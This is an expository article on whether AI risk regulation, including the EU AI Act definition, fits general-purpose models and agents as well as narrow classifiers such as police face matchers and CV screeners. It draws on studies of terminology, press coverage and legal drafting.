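# Narrow classifiers, general-purpose models and the single category "AI" in risk policy

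## Narrow systems, general-purpose models and agents

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the common name for computer systems that perform tasks people normally need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, writing a letter or planning a journey. These systems work in very different ways. Over the past decade governments have written laws, audit rules and technical standards for AI, including the European Union's AI Act and a growing number of US state laws. Many of these texts use a single definition for all such systems. Some legal scholars and computer scientists argue that lawmakers were thinking of older systems, each built for one task, and that the resulting rules fit newer systems poorly.

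The dispute concerns three kinds of technology. A narrow system does one set task, such as matching faces or scoring loan applicants. A general-purpose model is trained on broad data without a set task and has many uses. The large language models behind chatbots are the main example. An AI agent, usually built on a general-purpose model, plans and carries out a series of actions using tools, with limited human supervision.

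### Narrow classifiers

The most common narrow system is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as "same person" and "different person". Its developers choose the task first, then collect examples and label each one with the right answer. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The developers keep some labelled examples out of training so that they can measure how often the finished program errs on new cases.

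Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a yes. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) explains how this works in face recognition. A neural network trained on large collections of labelled faces turns each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. The matcher scores how similar two embeddings are and compares the score with the threshold. A false match occurs when it accepts photographs of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects two photographs of one person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

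Suppose a face matcher wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in 100,000. This is a good rate for a phone lock, because a stranger who picks up the phone has one chance in 100,000 of opening it. Now suppose the police use the same matcher, at the same threshold, to search a million faces for someone who is not among them. The matcher makes a million comparisons, so the expected number of wrong matches is 1,000,000 × 1/100,000, or 10 per search. *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition products, gives the general formula for the chance that such a search returns at least one wrong match: 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate and N is the number of faces searched. In this example, the chance exceeds 99.99%.

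The formula assumes that a search amounts to N separate comparisons. Most search algorithms work that way, but according to NIST a significant minority do not, and some of those adjust their scores so that the size of the gallery makes no difference. The best products also perform far better than the one in the example. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's summary of NIST results, reports on searches of a gallery of 12 million police photographs. The most accurate product missed 0.12% of the people in the gallery, at a setting where 0.3% of searches for people not in it raised a false alarm. Under the simple formula, that false alarm rate would require a false match rate of about one in four billion.

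Slides by Grother, who has led NIST's face recognition evaluations, show how the threshold affects a single search. The eight best candidates score 3.142, 2.998, 1.626 and so on down to 0.016. A human reviewer looks at all eight if there is no threshold, but a threshold of 3.0 leaves only the first, which the system can treat as the answer without review.

British police have had to make this choice. They search about 19 million custody photographs some 25,000 times a month, and trained staff must check every candidate by eye, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the police matcher on a smaller gallery of about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false alarms, but only 91.9% of searches found the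 right person. At 0.8, false alarms occurred in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects and 9.9% for Black women.

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. Even if that decision was indefensible, the bias and the loss of potential matches from reducing it were both known as percentages, because the matcher had one task and every test search had a right answer.

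### General-purpose models

Developers start building a general-purpose model by gathering enormous amounts of text, and often images and sound, with no particular use in mind. They then train the model to predict pieces of this data that they have hidden from it. Some language models predict a missing word in the middle of a sentence, while the models behind chatbots predict the next word. Researchers call this method self-supervised learning. Nobody needs to label the data, because the original text already contains the answer. This first stage, called pre-training, exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

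Filling gaps in text is, strictly speaking, a task, but hardly anyone wants a machine that does only that. To do it well across every kind of writing, the model has to form an internal representation of how words relate to each other. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that this representation lets the model respond to requests it wasn't trained for. The paper leaves open whether the representation should be called "meaning".

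Developers and users then have two main ways to direct the model. Fine-tuning continues the training and changes the model's weights, which are its internal numbers. A hospital supplier might train a general model further on radiological images, or a chatbot company might reward the model for answers that people prefer. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The user describes the job in words, and the same model translates a contract, writes a program or grades an essay. A narrow system usually has to be replaced with a new model, built from scratch, when the task changes. Fine-tuning only modifies a model that already works, and people can do it without knowing how the original developers built the model or telling them what it will be used for.

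Users interact with a model through other software. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose to reserve "model" for the trained parameters and their architecture, and to use "system" for the model together with its other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, content filters and web access. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 policy and standards documents as well as the academic literature, and found that the boundary between model and system is often ambiguous. This ambiguity complicates any law that gives different duties to suppliers of models and suppliers of systems.

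### What an agent adds

Developers build an agent by surrounding a model with software, known as scaffolding, that turns the model's output into actions. The user states a goal in ordinary language. The model breaks the goal into steps and chooses the first one, and the scaffolding carries it out, perhaps by opening a web page, running a program or sending a message. The scaffolding returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. This loop continues until the model judges that the goal has been reached or something stops it.

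An agent uses tools to act outside the conversation and memory to keep track of details over a long task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions Manus, an agent that searches the web, develops software and makes purchases online. It also rates agents as riskier than systems that only answer questions, because people have less chance to intervene before a failure causes harm.

If an employer tells an agent to fill a vacancy, the agent might rewrite the advertisement, look for candidates, read their CVs, rank them, write to some and book interviews. A classifier gives each CV a score, which an auditor can compare with a standard for the correct answer. The agent produces a sequence of actions, which may differ between runs even when the result is the same, and an early mistake may affect every later step.

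### Where Wang and colleagues draw the line

Wang and colleagues, three computer scientists and a law professor, distinguish systems by how developers train them. A task-specific, or "narrow", system learns to reproduce known answers to a defined task, almost always from labelled examples. A general-purpose model learns by self-supervision and is trained for no other task. General-purpose models are usually large and use particular architectures, but Wang and colleagues consider these features consequences or design habits rather than part of the definition. An agent built on a language model counts as general-purpose.

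They derive four differences that they think regulators should care about:

- A general-purpose model makes a poor target for regulation, because one model can serve uses as unlike as lending decisions and children's stories, whose risks have little in common.
- It is hard to evaluate, because without a set task there is no obvious right answer to measure it against.
- It raises legal problems that narrow systems hardly touched, such as copyright in generated images, defamation by chatbot and assistance with chemical or biological weapons.
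- It reaches the public through a long chain of developers, adapters, integrators and deployers, which makes it harder to settle who should answer for a harm.

### Borderline cases

The distinction between narrow and general-purpose systems is clear enough for a police face matcher and a chatbot, but less clear when someone gives a general-purpose model a narrow task.

When an employer instructs a language model to rank CVs, the job is as narrow as any classifier's, but Wang and colleagues keep the model in the general-purpose category even if the employer fine-tunes it for that one prediction. Experiments give them some support, though less than one might expect. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 186 job advertisements to build pairs of CVs in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and more. They then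 asked nine unadapted language models to pick the better candidate. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 96% of pairs. Larger and newer models generally beat smaller and older ones, and results were similar across three sets of instructions. The models were worse at recognising when two candidates were equally qualified. So a general model can do the narrow job well, and a tester can measure how well.

The number may soon change, however. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates in 17 occupations and wrote each one's CV in five forms: bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, polished prose and a text with file-conversion damage. The qualifications stayed the same. Six small open models scored each CV separately, and changing the presentation changed the resulting comparison between two candidates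 in roughly 29% to 46% of cases. These figures measure instability rather than error, since a change can correct a bad decision, and they include ties that became preferences. For two old-fashioned word-matching programs, the comparison changed in only 4% to 5% of cases, but they picked the better candidate only about half the time, and the test preserved many of the phrases that such programs look for.

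The request format also mattered. Google's small Gemma model went from 29% correct choices to 58% when Chen and Xiao used the chat format its developers had tuned it for. All six models are small, and Castleman and colleagues got steadier results with different instructions, which suggests that some of this fragility may disappear in larger models. But the classifier in such a case is the model and the instruction together, so an employer who rewrites the instruction, or whose supplier updates the model, has a different classifier from the one tested.

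A multimodal model, which takes images as well as text, may be able to compare faces even though nobody built it to do so. In *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026), researchers used two methods to look for leading politicians in Instagram pictures. The first method used one specialised network to locate each face and another to compare it with a small database of known faces, after which the software attached a name. The second method was to prompt GPT-4o, a general-purpose model.

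General-purpose models have been much worse than specialised ones at matching faces, at least among those that researchers could test. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, asked open models whether two photographs showed the same person. The best model averaged 81% accuracy across six datasets, compared with 97% for a specialised matcher and 50% for guessing. Dataset licences prevented them from testing commercial models, so the results are weak evidence of what the largest current models can do.

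Öztürk and colleagues asked a similar set of models for a similarity score from 0 to 100, which makes it possible to set a threshold. Only four of them produced scores fine-grained enough to reach a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, a hundred times looser than the rate in the police example above. On one benchmark, five of eight models had their highest error rate on white faces, whereas studies of dedicated matchers have often found the highest error rates for darker-skinned groups.

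The form of the question may even affect which model looks better. On the same collection of faces, the general-purpose Qwen2-VL-7B was slightly more accurate than FaceLLM-8B, a model tuned for faces, in a study that asked for a yes or a no (68% against 67% correct). In another study, which asked for a score, FaceLLM-8B was clearly ahead, with an error rate of 29% against 34%. The studies also differ in how they chose the cut-off and combined images, so the form of the question alone may not explain the reversal.

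A model may also try to identify a face without a gallery or threshold. *Contrastive Privacy* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers obscured a photograph of the actor Leonardo DiCaprio and asked Google's Gemini to identify the people in it. Gemini named two other public figures, and gave different guesses when the researchers repeated the question. It is unclear whether Gemini should count as a face recognition system, because it has some of the capability but no stated error rate, and its developer did not set out to sell a face matcher.

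BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is also hard to classify as narrow or general-purpose. Google trained it to fill in masked words, so a definition based on training would put it with the general-purpose models. But it does not write fluent new text, and engineers have mostly fine-tuned it into classifiers for tasks such as sorting messages or detecting spam. A definition based on whether a system produces content or predictions would therefore put it with the narrow systems. Wang and colleagues cite BERT as a difficulty for their own definition. They also concede that developers build some self-supervised systems for specific tasks, and sometimes adapt a narrow model to a related task instead of rebuilding it.

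Specialised biology models show that breadth and danger are separate matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, and Evo 2, which works on genetic sequences, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt them to various tasks, such as finding binding sites or designing peptides. Neither can draft a letter or screen a CV, and most people would call both narrow. A test based on training might well separate them, since Evo 2 learned by predicting the next letter of DNA and AlphaFold 3 learned largely from known structures. Neither adaptability nor training method shows how dangerous a model is. A system that can only design proteins could still help somebody design a toxin, while much of a chatbot's additional range consists of harmless tasks such as writing stories and formatting spreadsheets.

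### The argument in five premises

The argument that AI rules fit general-purpose agents poorly consists of the claims below, the fifth of which is the conclusion. A person can accept some of them without accepting the rest.

1. Public and legislative language groups these systems together. Newspapers, companies and statutes use "AI" for face matchers, language models and agents alike.
2. The people who drafted the main instruments had the harms of narrow systems in view, such as biased hiring tools, wrong face matches and unexplained credit refusals.
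3. The instruments presuppose a fixed purpose, accuracy that somebody can measure, behaviour that stays stable after testing, and a known chain of responsibility from developer to user.
4. General-purpose agents lack these features.
5. So the instruments miss risk or misplace it. They miss it where no duty reaches a harm, and they misplace it where a duty falls on somebody who cannot control the harm, or at a moment when nobody can yet foresee it.

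Wang and colleagues defend something close to the second, third and fourth premises for general-purpose models as a whole, and conclude that regulators should mostly address uses and consequences. The premises require different kinds of evidence. Records of how people talk and how legislatures drafted their bills bear on the first two. The third depends on what the statutes require, which may vary between statutes or between chapters of the same one.

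The fourth is partly a question of engineering. It needs care because a model without a fixed purpose can be part of a system that has one, as the CV example shows. An agent that is only allowed to rebook train tickets is closer to a narrow system than an agent with a browser, a bank card and an open-ended goal.

The step to the fifth premise needs a separate argument, because a rule based on an outdated picture of the technology can still cover the harm. A ban on discrimination in hiring, for example, may apply whether a classifier, an agent or a manager ranked the applicants. Anyone who defends the conclusion has to identify particular duties and show that they don't cover agents or that they bind the wrong party.

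## The word "AI" in the press, in companies and in parliaments

The first premise holds that people use "AI" for very different systems, and examples are easy to find. It is harder to tell whether the shared word misleads anybody, partly because most studies of AI news measure topics and tone, such as how often articles mention danger, rather than the kind of system the reporter meant.

### News coverage before and after ChatGPT

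Journalists used "AI" for all sorts of products before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarises an earlier study of eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives that involved AI. The products included smartphones, running shoes and sex robots.

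Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. Coverage rose steeply, though the paper gives the increase as tenfold in one place and more than sixfold in another. Experts and political leaders became more prominent, and writers linked AI more closely with danger. The researchers also searched for "machine learning", the technical name for training programs on data, but the keyword proved redundant, apparently because stories about machine learning on popular news sites were also stories about "AI".

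Much of the later coverage concerned generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) collected 293,729 mainstream articles on it from January 2022 to July 2025, with peaks in January 2023, May 2023 and early 2024. The typical "AI" in a news story is therefore probably a chatbot or a similar system. This evidence is only indirect, because the collection does not measure how many other articles were about face recognition or credit scoring.

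Researchers who study the press tend to adopt its vocabulary. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024 for 41 keywords, ranging from predictive policing and facial recognition to large language models. Filters, paywalls and dead links removed most of the results, leaving 42,853 articles from 27 countries. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify the articles that reported effects of AI and to summarise the negative effects, which produced 47,731 summaries.

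Societal risks were the most common, followed by risks to legal rights, unsafe content, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks. The team had first tried to group the summaries by the context of AI use, but each group contained several types of harm, so they sorted by harm instead. This is a sensible way to compare countries, but it could put a wrongful arrest after a false face match in the same category as a libel by a chatbot.

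The press does more than repeat what companies say about AI. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes Magalhães and Smit's study of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* and *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. They found a good deal of tension and doubt, along with a recurring assumption that AI's impact is unavoidable even if its course is uncertain. The breadth of the word "AI" reinforces that assumption. A city council can refuse to buy face recognition whatever happens to chatbots, but this is easy to forget after reading a headline that AI is coming.

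### Shifts within a single text

Some writers move from one kind of AI system to another without saying so. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines 31 texts on AI by prominent commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. It quotes one in which a group of leading computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, write that "AI has already surpassed human abilities in narrow domains". The same passage then describes AI systems in general as faster than people, able to absorb more knowledge and easy to replicate by the million. Any program can be copied, but "absorbing knowledge" describes the training of a language model much better than it describes a program that only plays chess.

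*The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025), an essay against this habit from the Brookings Institution think tank, contains a clearer mistake. It cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey as showing that the share of companies using generative AI rose from 55% in 2023 to 78% in 2024. The highest regional figure it then gives is 74%, for North America. A worldwide share cannot be higher than the highest regional share, so the 78% must refer to something else.

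The likely explanation is also in the essay, which puts the gap between use of generative AI and use of AI in general at 22 percentage points in 2023 and 7 points in 2024. If 55% and 78% are the figures for all AI, then generative AI stood at 33% and 71%, which fits the regional numbers. If so, use of generative AI more than doubled in a year, while the printed figures show a rise of about two fifths.

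Allaham and colleagues also shift from one kind of AI to another, though less conspicuously. They use language models to explain why risk assessments should include people outside the industry, since some risks appear only once the public starts using a system. But their examples of what journalists can uncover are the Dutch child benefit scandal and COMPAS, an American program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In both cases, public authorities scored people. The general point still holds, because reporters can investigate chatbots too, but they would need different methods. A reporter can compare a defendant's score with what the defendant later did, whereas most chatbot conversations leave no such outcome to check.

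### Selling software as AI

Companies have a financial reason to use the word "AI" broadly. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) cites an estimate that firms identified as AI companies raise 15% to 50% more per funding round than other technology start-ups, though some of that difference may come from the businesses themselves rather than the label. The paper also mentions "AI washing", the practice of presenting ordinary software as AI. One of its examples is Salesforce's "Einstein AI", parts of which rely on basic regression, a method that statisticians used long before computers.

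Salesforce's label would be hard to prove false, since many textbooks present regression as the simplest form of machine learning. American regulators have had more success with specific claims. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000. The commission said Delphia had told clients that it fed their data into AI that helped choose investments, when it had no such capability.

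The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, brought a case that year against DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer". The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. It also acted against IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, for claiming that its product had no racial or gender bias and that the company had trained it on millions of faces. The commission said the training images showed about 100,000 people.

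These cases involved a missing capability, an untested chatbot and exaggerated claims about a face matcher. The two agencies could deal with all of them under older rules against deception, which require statements to be true and supported, so neither had to decide what counts as AI.

What counts as AI matters more when a law imposes duties on AI as such. A supplier that has advertised its regression software as AI then has a reason to describe it to a regulator as routine statistics. Whether this works depends on how the law defines an AI system. Both descriptions may be defensible, because everyday usage sets no fixed limit on how simple software called "AI" can be.

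*Strategic polysemy in AI discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that technical terms such as "hallucination", "alignment" and "agent" combine a narrow technical sense with broader everyday associations. An engineer may call a program an agent because it runs in a loop and uses tools, but a customer may think the word means that the program understands an assignment and can take responsibility for it.

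### Officials who did not count face recognition as AI

Officials have sometimes understood the word "AI" too narrowly. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) describe earlier research in which local government employees did not regard two surveillance tools as AI. These were automated licence-plate readers, which use camera images, and software that compares photographs of suspects with booking photographs, a form of face recognition. Employees who think this way might never apply a city's rule on AI to either tool.

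Krafft and colleagues put the same tools to 98 AI researchers in 2019, together with four other devices, and asked whether each was based on AI. They found broad agreement on every item but one:

| Technology | Researchers who agreed that it is based on AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Licence-plate reader | 80% |
| Booking photo comparison | 74% |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
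| Infrared camera | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

The team then compared researchers' definitions with those in 40 policy documents published from 2017 to 2019 by governments, companies and non-governmental organisations. They checked whether each definition compared machines with people or with an ideal of correct reasoning and goal-directed action. In a second survey, of 86 researchers, 65% preferred an example definition based on the ideal, whereas 57% of the definitions in the policy documents compared AI with human thought or behaviour. By a cruder test, the word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of those that researchers wrote themselves, although only 18 researchers wrote one. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

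In its 2018 report *Algorithms in decision-making*, the Science and Technology Committee of the British House of Commons described AI as statistical tools and algorithms that form software able "to simulate elements of human behaviour". This description is too grand for the scoring programs that a report with that title would probably cover. It also fits a licence-plate reader badly, since reading number plates at motorway speed is not typical human behaviour.

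This complicates the argument. In 2019 some officials kept face matching and "AI" apart, so the habit of grouping them together is neither universal nor very old. And if policy writers had human-like machines in mind, the second premise, that narrow systems dominated their thinking, becomes less obvious. Krafft and colleagues feared that regulators would instead attend to hypothetical machines and neglect the ones in use. However, the documents in their sample were mostly guidelines and recommendations, and legislators may have worked from different examples when they drafted binding rules.

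Krafft and colleagues recommended the definition adopted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. They favoured it because it clearly includes licence-plate readers. They wanted a broad legal category so that narrow systems would not escape regulation.

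### What the label does to people's judgement

In two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, the term used for the same system affected how complex people thought it was and how much they trusted it. People thought a system was more complex when it was described as "artificial intelligence" than when it was described with terms such as "algorithm", "computer" or "automated system".

Candrian and Scherer studied how the label "AI" affects trust after a system makes a mistake. In their first study, 286 people predicted students' grades over 12 rounds with the help of a forecast. Half believed the forecast came from an "AI" system and half believed it came from an "algorithmic" one, but everyone saw the same numbers. The forecasts were nearly perfect for five rounds, wrong by more than 20% in the sixth, and nearly perfect afterwards. After the error, average trust on a scale from 0 to 100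 was 67 in the AI group and 57 in the algorithm group.

A second study, with 657 people who forecast share or cryptocurrency prices, produced a smaller gap of 67 to 63, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Candrian and Scherer attribute the difference to how permanent the fault seems, because people expect an algorithm to repeat its mistake but expect AI to learn.

The participants had good reason to think so, because the researchers had given them a description of the system with each label, as self-learning in one group and rule-based in the other. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the word and the description, and the word alone may have a smaller effect.

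The expectation that AI learns from use is also wrong for many products. As Garibay-Petersen and colleagues point out, popular language models such as ChatGPT do not learn continuously from their conversations, because their weights stay fixed after training. A face matcher with fixed weights will also make the same error on the same pair of photographs until somebody changes the software or the threshold. If the label "AI" makes users more forgiving of errors, it may do so even for systems that do not learn from them.

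People sometimes respond better to the word "algorithm" than to an alternative. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, compared it with "chatbot" in two studies, with 115 and 568 participants. People preferred advice labelled as coming from an algorithm and were more likely to follow it, both for predicting share prices and for judging romantic attraction, where one might have expected them to prefer a chatbot.

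Other changes of wording made no measurable difference. *What's in a name?* reports a survey of 93 staff in a regional health system, which asked some about "artificial intelligence" and others about "augmented human intelligence". The two groups' answers differed by at most 0.22 points on a five-point scale. The survey could detect a difference of more than 0.8 points but could easily have missed a modest one, and both phrases contain the word "intelligence". *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) tested product descriptions that attributed human qualities to software, and people were no more likely to choose those products than ones described in plain terms.

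So a label can shift trust by a few points, and the size and direction of the shift depend on the alternative label. The experiments don't show whether bad news about one kind of AI changes what people believe about another, which matters more for the first premise. A study would have to show people a story about, say, a wrongful arrest after a face match and then ask how much they trust a chatbot.

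### Whether to replace the word

In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask readers to imagine a world with no words for particular forms of transport, only "vehicle". People there argue fiercely about whether vehicles harm the environment, without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means lorries. When engineers make a breakthrough in rockets, the press reports that vehicles have become faster, and customers ask their dealers when the faster ones will arrive.

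The thought experiment shows how an advance in one technology can improve the reputation of another. A company selling software to predict which employees will succeed may benefit from public amazement at chatbots, even if its own product has not improved in years. The comparison is weaker on the boundaries between types, because an employer can turn a language model into a CV-ranking tool with a paragraph of instructions, while nothing similar turns a lorry into a bicycle. "Vehicle" is also a useful category in real legal systems, which set licences and speed limits for particular types within it.

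Kerry and Mishra support their case against the single word "AI" with data from Papers with Code, a website that collected AI benchmark results. They sorted its more than 20,000 tasks into domains such as vision, robotics, medical diagnosis and language. They argue that a system for protein folding or spatial reasoning poses different risks and needs different tests from one that writes text. They mainly object that policy debates now centre on language models, because this focus could draw investment and attention away from other kinds of AI.

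A count of tasks shows how varied the research is, but not how many kinds of rule a government needs, since thousands of benchmarks might raise the same few legal issues. Kerry and Mishra also report that generative tools are rapidly taking over work that specialised systems used to do, such as face recognition, medical imaging and fraud detection. Customer service chatbots now classify requests and retrieve documents as well as talk. This makes separate names more useful for describing what a product does but less reliable as a guide to the technology inside it.

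*Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (Williams and Winters, 2025), written for two American advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Consumer Federation of America, calls "AI" a marketing term and proposes that policymakers use "automated systems" as the general name. It divides these into generative AI, automated decision or recommendation systems, and biometric systems such as fingerprint and face recognition. It also asks lawmakers to name the technology, setting or harm that a bill addresses. For example, a bill might require tests of accuracy and bias for automated decision systems, or ban chatbots from conducting therapy.

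Williams and Winters note that none of that year's "AI bills" regulated everything people call AI. They believe the broad word still makes each bill look like a vote on technological progress, which suits companies that would rather have no rules. Their proposed replacement is just as broad, since it includes spam filters and Google Maps, but "automated" implies less ability than "intelligent". The earlier experiments on terminology give this some support, because people thought "automated systems" were less complex than "artificial intelligence". The proposal's specific terms matter most, however, and a legislator could use them under either heading.

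A broad word can also help the public notice what different systems have in common. Many of the researchers Krafft and colleagues surveyed connected both booking photo software and Siri with oppression and discrimination, although one identifies faces and the other answers questions. Kerry and Mishra themselves observe that bias, misinformation, copyright disputes and security problems existed before language models. Someone who has followed the debate over biased face recognition already knows some of the questions to ask about a chatbot that screens tenants.

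The broad category "AI" also has a political advantage. In 2025 Republicans in the US House of Representatives tried to stop states from regulating AI, and Williams and Winters recount that the plan failed after a backlash from lawmakers, public interest groups and the public. Because the moratorium would have applied to the whole category, parents worried about companion chatbots and tenants worried about rent-setting software had a common reason to oppose it. Separate campaigns over each technology might have drawn fewer people.

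Garibay-Petersen and colleagues are less hopeful about the current use of the word, though they agree that public argument over AI could be good for democracy. They find that many influential commentators describe AI as an independent force and play down the people who build and manage it. Campaigners have also worked without the term "AI". Allaham and colleagues note that the idea of "algorithmic accountability" grew out of journalists' investigations.

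With more exact terms, people would still disagree about where a product belongs. Williams and Winters twice list software that uses personal data to set individual prices, once as agentic AI under the generative heading and once among automated decision systems.

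## Legal definitions of an AI system

In the European Union, whether the AI Act covers a company's product depends first on the definition of an "AI system" in Article 3(1). This is the first of 68 definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, none of which defines an agent.

### The EU definition, element by element

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements. An AI system is machine-based, works with some autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It has explicit or implicit objectives, and it infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, which can influence physical or virtual environments. Several elements exclude almost no software. All software runs on a machine, for example, and "virtual environments" include data flows and other programs.

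The threshold for autonomy is low. A program meets it even if a person must type in the inputs, as long as that person does not also dictate the output. Only tools under full manual control fail it, so a spam filter and an agent that works unsupervised for a week both pass. The level of autonomy matters later, when a provider plans how people will oversee the system.

Adaptiveness means a system keeps learning while in use. The definition uses the word "may", so adaptiveness is optional, and a face matcher with fixed weights can be an AI system.

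The main criterion in the definition is inference. The European Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the way developers built the system. If inference meant only deriving an output from an input, even a pocket calculator would qualify. The Commission accepts two families of technique: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based methods. In the second family, experts encode facts and rules and the program reasons from them, as early programs for medical diagnosis did.

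The guidelines list both spam filters and language models under machine learning, although spam filters learn from labelled examples and language models do not need them. Wang and colleagues base their distinction on this difference in training, but it does not matter under the EU definition because either method satisfies the element.

The listed outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The list is open because it begins with "such as". The four kinds also overlap. For example, a recommendation to hire somebody becomes a decision if the software carries it out automatically.

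### From the OECD definition to the EU one

According to *Recital 12*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the act's articles, the definition should stay close to the work of international organisations. In practice that means the OECD, from whose texts most legal definitions of AI descend, as Sun and colleagues found. The two OECD versions appear in a handbook for lawmakers from Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, by Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), *Defining Technologies of our Time*. The EU wording follows the later one closely:

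| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, revised 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| What the system does | Makes outputs | Infers how to generate outputs | Infers how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | The same, plus content |
| Environments | Real or virtual | Physical or virtual | Physical or virtual |
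| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | Varies between systems | Optional |

The change to the first row matters for agents, which may set some of their own goals. Margaret Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher who wrote the chapter on the 2023 text in Adams and colleagues' handbook, gives the example of a system that adopts the goal of fetching bread after someone tells it to make a sandwich. She still thinks the new wording is a mistake, because it is unclear what an implicit objective is and because the definition no longer mentions people, even though a person chose the original goal.

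Adding "content" to the list of outputs changed less than one might expect. The handbook's timeline attributes the push to revise such definitions to ChatGPT and the generative systems that followed it. Yet the European Commission notes that content is technically a sequence of predictions or decisions, and explains that it is listed separately because generative systems produce so much of it. Nathan Walker, another contributor to the handbook, similarly writes that the 2020 US federal definition, which copies the OECD's 2019 list, arguably covers generative AI already, but that omitting "content" leaves room for another reading.

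So the extra word removed a possible defence for the maker of a chatbot, but the definition still covered chatbots and loan-scoring programs without distinguishing between them. The 2019 list weakly supports the premise that drafters had narrow systems in mind. Scoring programs supply predictions, recommendations and decisions to managers and officials, but those three words are broad enough to describe most of what any computer produces.

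### What the Commission leaves out

Recital 12 excludes simple traditional software and programs that only carry out rules written by people. The European Commission sorts the exclusions into four groups:

- Systems that improve or speed up established mathematical methods, such as a physics simulation of the weather that uses machine learning to approximate turbulence.
- Basic data processing, such as an ordinary spreadsheet, a database search or a dashboard of sales figures.
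- Classical heuristics, meaning hand-written rules of thumb, such as those in a chess program that searches through possible moves without having learned from data.
- Very simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast.

These exclusions address Mitchell's complaint that the OECD wording covers conventional weather forecasting, but they worsen another problem she raises. She objects that "infers" leaves out programs that people have long called AI, including the chess computer Deep Blue, and the guidelines place a chess program of that general kind outside the definition. Yet the same guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI, so they could be cited to support either classification of a chess program.

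The guidelines do not bind anyone, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the definition means.

### Five objects under the EU test

A lender's spreadsheet that rejects every applicant who earns less than €20,000 is not an AI system, because a person wrote the rule and the spreadsheet only applies it. This is true even if the rule is unfair.

A statistical credit score is much harder to classify. Suppose the lender's analysts fit a logistic regression to records of past loans, producing a formula that turns details such as income and debts into a probability of default. The formula is learned from labelled examples, as a spam filter is. But the guidelines exclude systems used to "accelerate and approximate" traditional methods "such as linear or logistic regression". This could mean that regression itself is outside the definition, or only that software for speeding it up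 is. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *What is an AI system*, interprets the guidelines as excluding linear regression.

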